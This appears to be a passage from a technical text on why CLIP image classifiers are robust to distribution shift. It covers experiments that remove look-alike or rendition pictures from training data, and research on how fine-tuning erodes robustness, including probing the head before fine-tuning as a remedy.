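Before CLIP appeared, Djolonga and colleagues pretrained networks on 1 to 13 million pictures from a larger version of ImageNet, then fine-tuned them on ordinary ImageNet. Using 13 million pictures and ten times as many training steps removed 20% to 30% of the errors on the shifted test sets, compared with short training on 1 million. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a much larger ResNet removed 5% to 20%. They say scale improved accuracy on ImageNet itself only marginally. But because they report shares of errors removed, it isn't clear how much effective robustness (accuracy beyond what source accuracy predicts) the networks had.

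CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness.

| Possible cause | Test | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pictures | Earlier experiments with random subsets of the training data | None |
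| Captions in training | The same pictures with captions or with class labels | None on most shifts |
| Captions in classification | More than a hundred variations in wording | No more than from mixing in random answers |
| Matching similar pairs | Several such training methods, using only ImageNet | Little or none |
| Kind of pictures | ImageNet compared with a more varied collection | Large |

To test the effect of training on captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of networks on the captions and another on the class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption-trained networks from CLIP's text network raised their accuracy but not their effective robustness.

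The networks trained with captions were weak, however, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on the Flickr text alone. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training produces robust networks. They pretrained a network on the pictures without their captions, then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used the matches as ordinary class labels, which gave labels to 11% of the pictures. This network had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection.

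So captions seem to help indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied pictures that nobody has sorted into classes. These experiments don't show why the varied pictures help. The pictures could teach a network features that work on any picture, or they could include the styles in the test sets.

### Removing the look-alikes

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. The collection contains near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-copies of only 0.04%. A CLIP network trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in the training data, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

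This correlation doesn't prove that the look-alikes cause the accuracy, since sketches that are common on the web may also be easy to recognise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the look-alikes and trained again. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION pictures and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet picture and deleted every LAION picture that resembled the sketch more closely. The test sketches were then no closer to the new training data than to ImageNet.

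Deleting these 8.3 million look-alikes lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. Ordinary ImageNet networks with the same accuracy on ImageNet, about 68%, would get roughly 14% of the sketches right, so the look-alikes account for about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. On ImageNet-R, the deletion lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. These results are the best evidence that CLIP's robustness comes from more than memorizing the test pictures.

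### Removing every drawing

After this deletion, the training data had fewer sketches of dogs that resembled the test sketches, but still had sketches of many other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same group, removed the whole style instead.

They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures, and 1,000 from each of twelve test sets, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural pictures keep fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions such as sketches and paintings have flat or simplified texture. They then trained classifiers on some of these labels and used them to sort the 200 million LAION pictures. They kept only the pictures classified with high confidence, which left 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because some sets of drawings contained photographs.

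The table gives the accuracy of CLIP networks on the cleaned test sets, in percent. Each network trained on 57 million pictures.

| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Training on natural pictures alone cut accuracy on renditions by more than half, but slightly raised accuracy on natural pictures. The natural-only collection also lacks ambiguous pictures such as collages, which make up at least a quarter of LAION, so the first two rows aren't enough to show that the missing renditions caused the drop. Adding renditions but no ambiguous pictures restored accuracy on renditions completely (last row), so the missing renditions were the cause.

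Even the network trained on natural pictures does far better than guessing on renditions, so a network can learn something about drawings from photographs. With more photographs in the training data, a network also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. But the 17.8% may be partly due to leftover drawings. On held-out LAION pictures, 95% of those that the classifier labeled natural were natural. If the same holds for the whole collection, almost 3 million of its 57 million pictures are not natural.

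The results of the two deletion experiments are compatible, because at least 6.4% of the training pictures left after the look-alikes were removed were still renditions. CLIP seems to need drawings in its training data, but not drawings that closely resemble the test pictures. It may recognize a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketches from pictures of other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave this question open, and their deletions don't settle it, because some sketches of dogs probably remained.

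The researchers expect the result to hold for larger collections, because removing renditions reduced accuracy by about the same proportion at every size from 4 million to 57 million pictures. They also expect it to hold for other styles and subjects, but haven't tested that.

### What counts as the source

A sketch is a very unusual input if the source is ImageNet, but CLIP's source is its own training data. At least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION pictures are renditions, so if the renditions in a test set were distributed like those in LAION, no density ratio would exceed about 13. LAION's renditions also number 16 million, more than twelve times the number of pictures in ImageNet's whole training set. In the earlier split, a rich network trained on such data has a small term 3 because the source covers the target, and a small term 4 because it has plenty of examples. It can therefore be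 accurate on sketches without being able to handle unfamiliar inputs.

This kind of robustness is just as useful to someone who wants to classify sketches, but it gives little reason to expect the same accuracy on a style missing from the training data. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP recognises printed text in pictures well but classified only 88% of handwritten MNIST digits correctly, fewer than a simple logistic regression on the pixels. They searched the training data and found almost no pictures like MNIST's. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than comparable standard networks except under natural shifts.

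OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't check how much a test set differs from it. As *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out, they have to rely on OpenAI's own analysis of overlap. Across 35 datasets, that analysis found that a median of 2.2% of the test pictures had near-copies in the training data, and these rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But a search for near-copies doesn't detect other training pictures in the same style as the test pictures, which mattered much more in the LAION experiments.

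The same difficulty arises with any language model or multimodal model whose developer keeps the training data private. Without knowing the source distribution, outsiders can't estimate density ratios or tell whether a test input lies within the support. High accuracy could mean that the model handles new inputs well or that the inputs weren't new. If accuracy is low, such inputs may have been rare in training or may just be harder. Testers can avoid inputs that were in the training data by using material created after the developer collected it, but a new picture can still be in a style that the training data included.

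We also can't assume that findings about images carry over to text. Radford and colleagues cited a study of question-answering models that found little effective robustness, and they left open at the time whether zero-shot language models would do better.

### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

Many users fine-tune a broadly trained network on a smaller dataset for their own task, which can undo some of the benefit of broad training. Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's features fixed and fitted a logistic regression to them using ImageNet's training labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure, but fell on all four test sets listed above, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R).

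Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) tracked this loss during fine-tuning in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10, and networks pretrained on Google's collection of 300 million pictures to classify ImageNet. They measured effective robustness after every pass through the data. It rose to a peak partway through, then declined. By the end it had vanished on CIFAR-10.1 and the rebuilt ImageNet, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness. The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining data.

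In these experiments, effective robustness declined while accuracy on both source and target was still rising, so a loss of effective robustness doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy on the target.

At their peak, the pretrained networks also made different mistakes from ordinary ones. Mania and Sra's explanation of the line requires that better classifiers rarely fail where worse ones succeed, and the pretrained networks violated this condition more often than the others. Every ordinary network in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test pictures. The best pretrained network got 10% of these right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The researchers looked through the 237 pictures that the best pretrained network got right and saw no pattern.

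They then tried to preserve the robustness. One idea was that the network lost it by forgetting its pretraining. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but didn't improve effective robustness. Keeping the original ImageNet classes as the possible answers didn't help either. Training on harder examples raised effective robustness but lowered final accuracy.

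Fine-tuning sometimes removes only part of the benefit. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that OpenCLIP networks became less robust when fine-tuned on ImageNet but stayed significantly more robust than networks trained only on ImageNet.

### How fine-tuning distorts good features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues explain how fine-tuning can do harm even when the pretrained features are good. They compare it with linear probing, which freezes those features and trains only a new last layer, called the head.

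For example, suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies this feature by a number v, so v = 1 gives the true rule. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero.

1. The head is new, so v starts at an arbitrary value, such as 0.
2. Gradient descent changes v and b₁ together until v·b₁ = 1, which fits the data. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant along the way, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27.
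3. Since x₂ is always zero, b₂ receives no gradient and stays at 1, like the weight of a dead pixel.
4. The result is y = x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is perfect on the fine-tuning data and wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero.

If v starts at 2, fine-tuning gives y = x₁ + 1.82x₂. Linear probing keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and finds v = 1, which is correct for every input.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the network starts with perfect features and a random head, it has some error outside the directions of its training data at every moment of fine-tuning, so stopping early can't remove it. But fine-tuning can correct features that don't quite suit the new task, which linear probing can't do, so fine-tuning usually does better on the source.

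Their remedy is to train the head by linear probing first, then fine-tune the whole network starting from that head. In the example, v would start at 1, so nothing would need to change. The table gives percent accuracy under shift for some of the ten shifts they tested, and the average over all ten.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
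| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another collection of similar objects | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Satellite pictures of North America | Satellite pictures of Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Average of ten shifts | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On the source, fine-tuning averaged 85.1%, linear probing 82.9% and the combination 85.7%. Under shift, plain fine-tuning beat linear probing only on CIFAR-10.1 and the rebuilt ImageNet, the two targets that most resemble their sources. Even when Kumar and colleagues used target accuracy to choose when to stop training, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%, so overfitting doesn't explain fine-tuning's poor results on the other targets.

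The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. In one task, the networks learned to recognise types of animal, such as bears, from some species and were then tested on other species. Fine-tuning moved the features of source pictures by an average of 0.0188 and those of target pictures by 0.0167. The source features moved more, as predicted, but only slightly, whereas in the example the feature doesn't change at all for inputs that differ only in x₂. Starting from a probed head made both movements about 20 times smaller, so the remedy may work mainly because it changes the network so little.

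Distorted features also can't be the only reason that fine-tuning reduces robustness. Radford and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to CLIP's features without changing them, and most of the effective robustness still disappeared. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness faded whether they trained the whole network or only the last layer. A head fitted to ImageNet can give weight to features that predict labels well only on that dataset, and probing before fine-tuning doesn't prevent that.
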